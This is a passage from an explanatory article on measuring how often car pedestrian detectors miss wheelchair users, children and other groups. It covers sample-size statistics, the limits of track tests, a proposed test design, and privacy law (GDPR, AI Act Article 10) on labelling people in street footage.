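People on foot are easy to find, so a tester can include many thousands of them, which roughly halves the number of wheelchair users needed, as the last column shows. Even so, the 591 children in the study by Li and colleagues would have been slightly too few to detect a 5-point gap reliably at that study's average miss rates, though they were more than enough to detect the 20-point gap it found.

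Comparing several groups raises the number of pictures needed. With six groups and a standard correction for multiple comparisons, it rises from 1,091 to about 1,700. A tester who wants results for wheelchair users at night needs that many nighttime pictures of them, because daytime pictures don't count.

Filming the same people for longer is a poor substitute. If *m* pictures of one person have a correlation of *r* in whether the detector misses them, they are worth:

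*m* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*] independent pictures

Forty pictures of the same person with a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as two independent pictures. The tester would still need about 560 people with forty pictures each, compared with 1,091 people with one picture each.

Track tests include too few runs to measure miss rates. A Euro NCAP laboratory usually checks three randomly chosen points in the standard part of each pedestrian scenario. If each run were an independent trial, a car that failed 63% of the time would still pass all three about once in twenty attempts. Miss rates therefore need to be measured on recorded pictures, while track tests are useful for checking that the car brakes once it has detected someone.

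An adequate test would combine them:

- The tester fixes the groups in advance, including children, wheelchair and scooter users, people with canes or walking frames, people on the ground, and people in reflective or dark clothing.
- The detector runs with the confidence threshold that the product uses, and the tester publishes each group's miss rate along with the gap and the margin of error.
- Results by distance and by light show whether the car finds each group early enough to stop.
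- Some wheelchairs and outfits stay secret until the test, so that developers can't train on the exact models.
- On the track, the laboratory repeats the standard scenarios with a few of these figures and counts needless braking in the same session.

The last item would take the least effort, since putting a different jacket on a dummy takes only a few minutes. IIHS has already shown that doing so can change the result.

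### The objection to labelling people

To calculate a miss rate for dark-skinned or disabled people, someone has to label them, and most people in street recordings never agreed to be labeled. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, specially protects information that reveals someone's ethnic origin or health, and the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2022 that information from which such facts can be inferred may count too. A collection of street videos searchable by "wheelchair" or "dark skin" would also help someone track those people. Annotators work from appearance, so they will label some people wrongly, including people whose disability doesn't show.

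One reply is that a test doesn't need names, number plates or places, and that a tester can delete the labels after calculating the results. If nobody can identify the people in the data, the GDPR no longer applies. But video of a whole person is hard to anonymise, because their clothes, wheelchair and usual route can identify them even if their face is blurred. Blurring may also change the detector's result.

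Article 10 of the AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't be enough. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. But the Act exempts cars from Article 10, so a carmaker can't simply rely on this permission.

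Using volunteers, as Casual Conversations and *PMMA* did, avoids most of the problem. A few hundred paid wheelchair users, filmed in their own chairs on many streets, would be enough for the numbers in the table, and they could describe themselves more accurately than any annotator could. Volunteers behave less naturally than passers-by and cost money to recruit, but these drawbacks are modest compared with secretly classifying strangers or leaving the miss rate unmeasured.

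A tester can often avoid labelling anyone's ethnicity by measuring how light or dark the visible skin is in the picture, which is closer to what a camera detector responds to. Clothing and posture labels, such as "reflective jacket" or "lying down", usually reveal little about who someone is, so privacy is no reason for the standard tests to leave those cases out.
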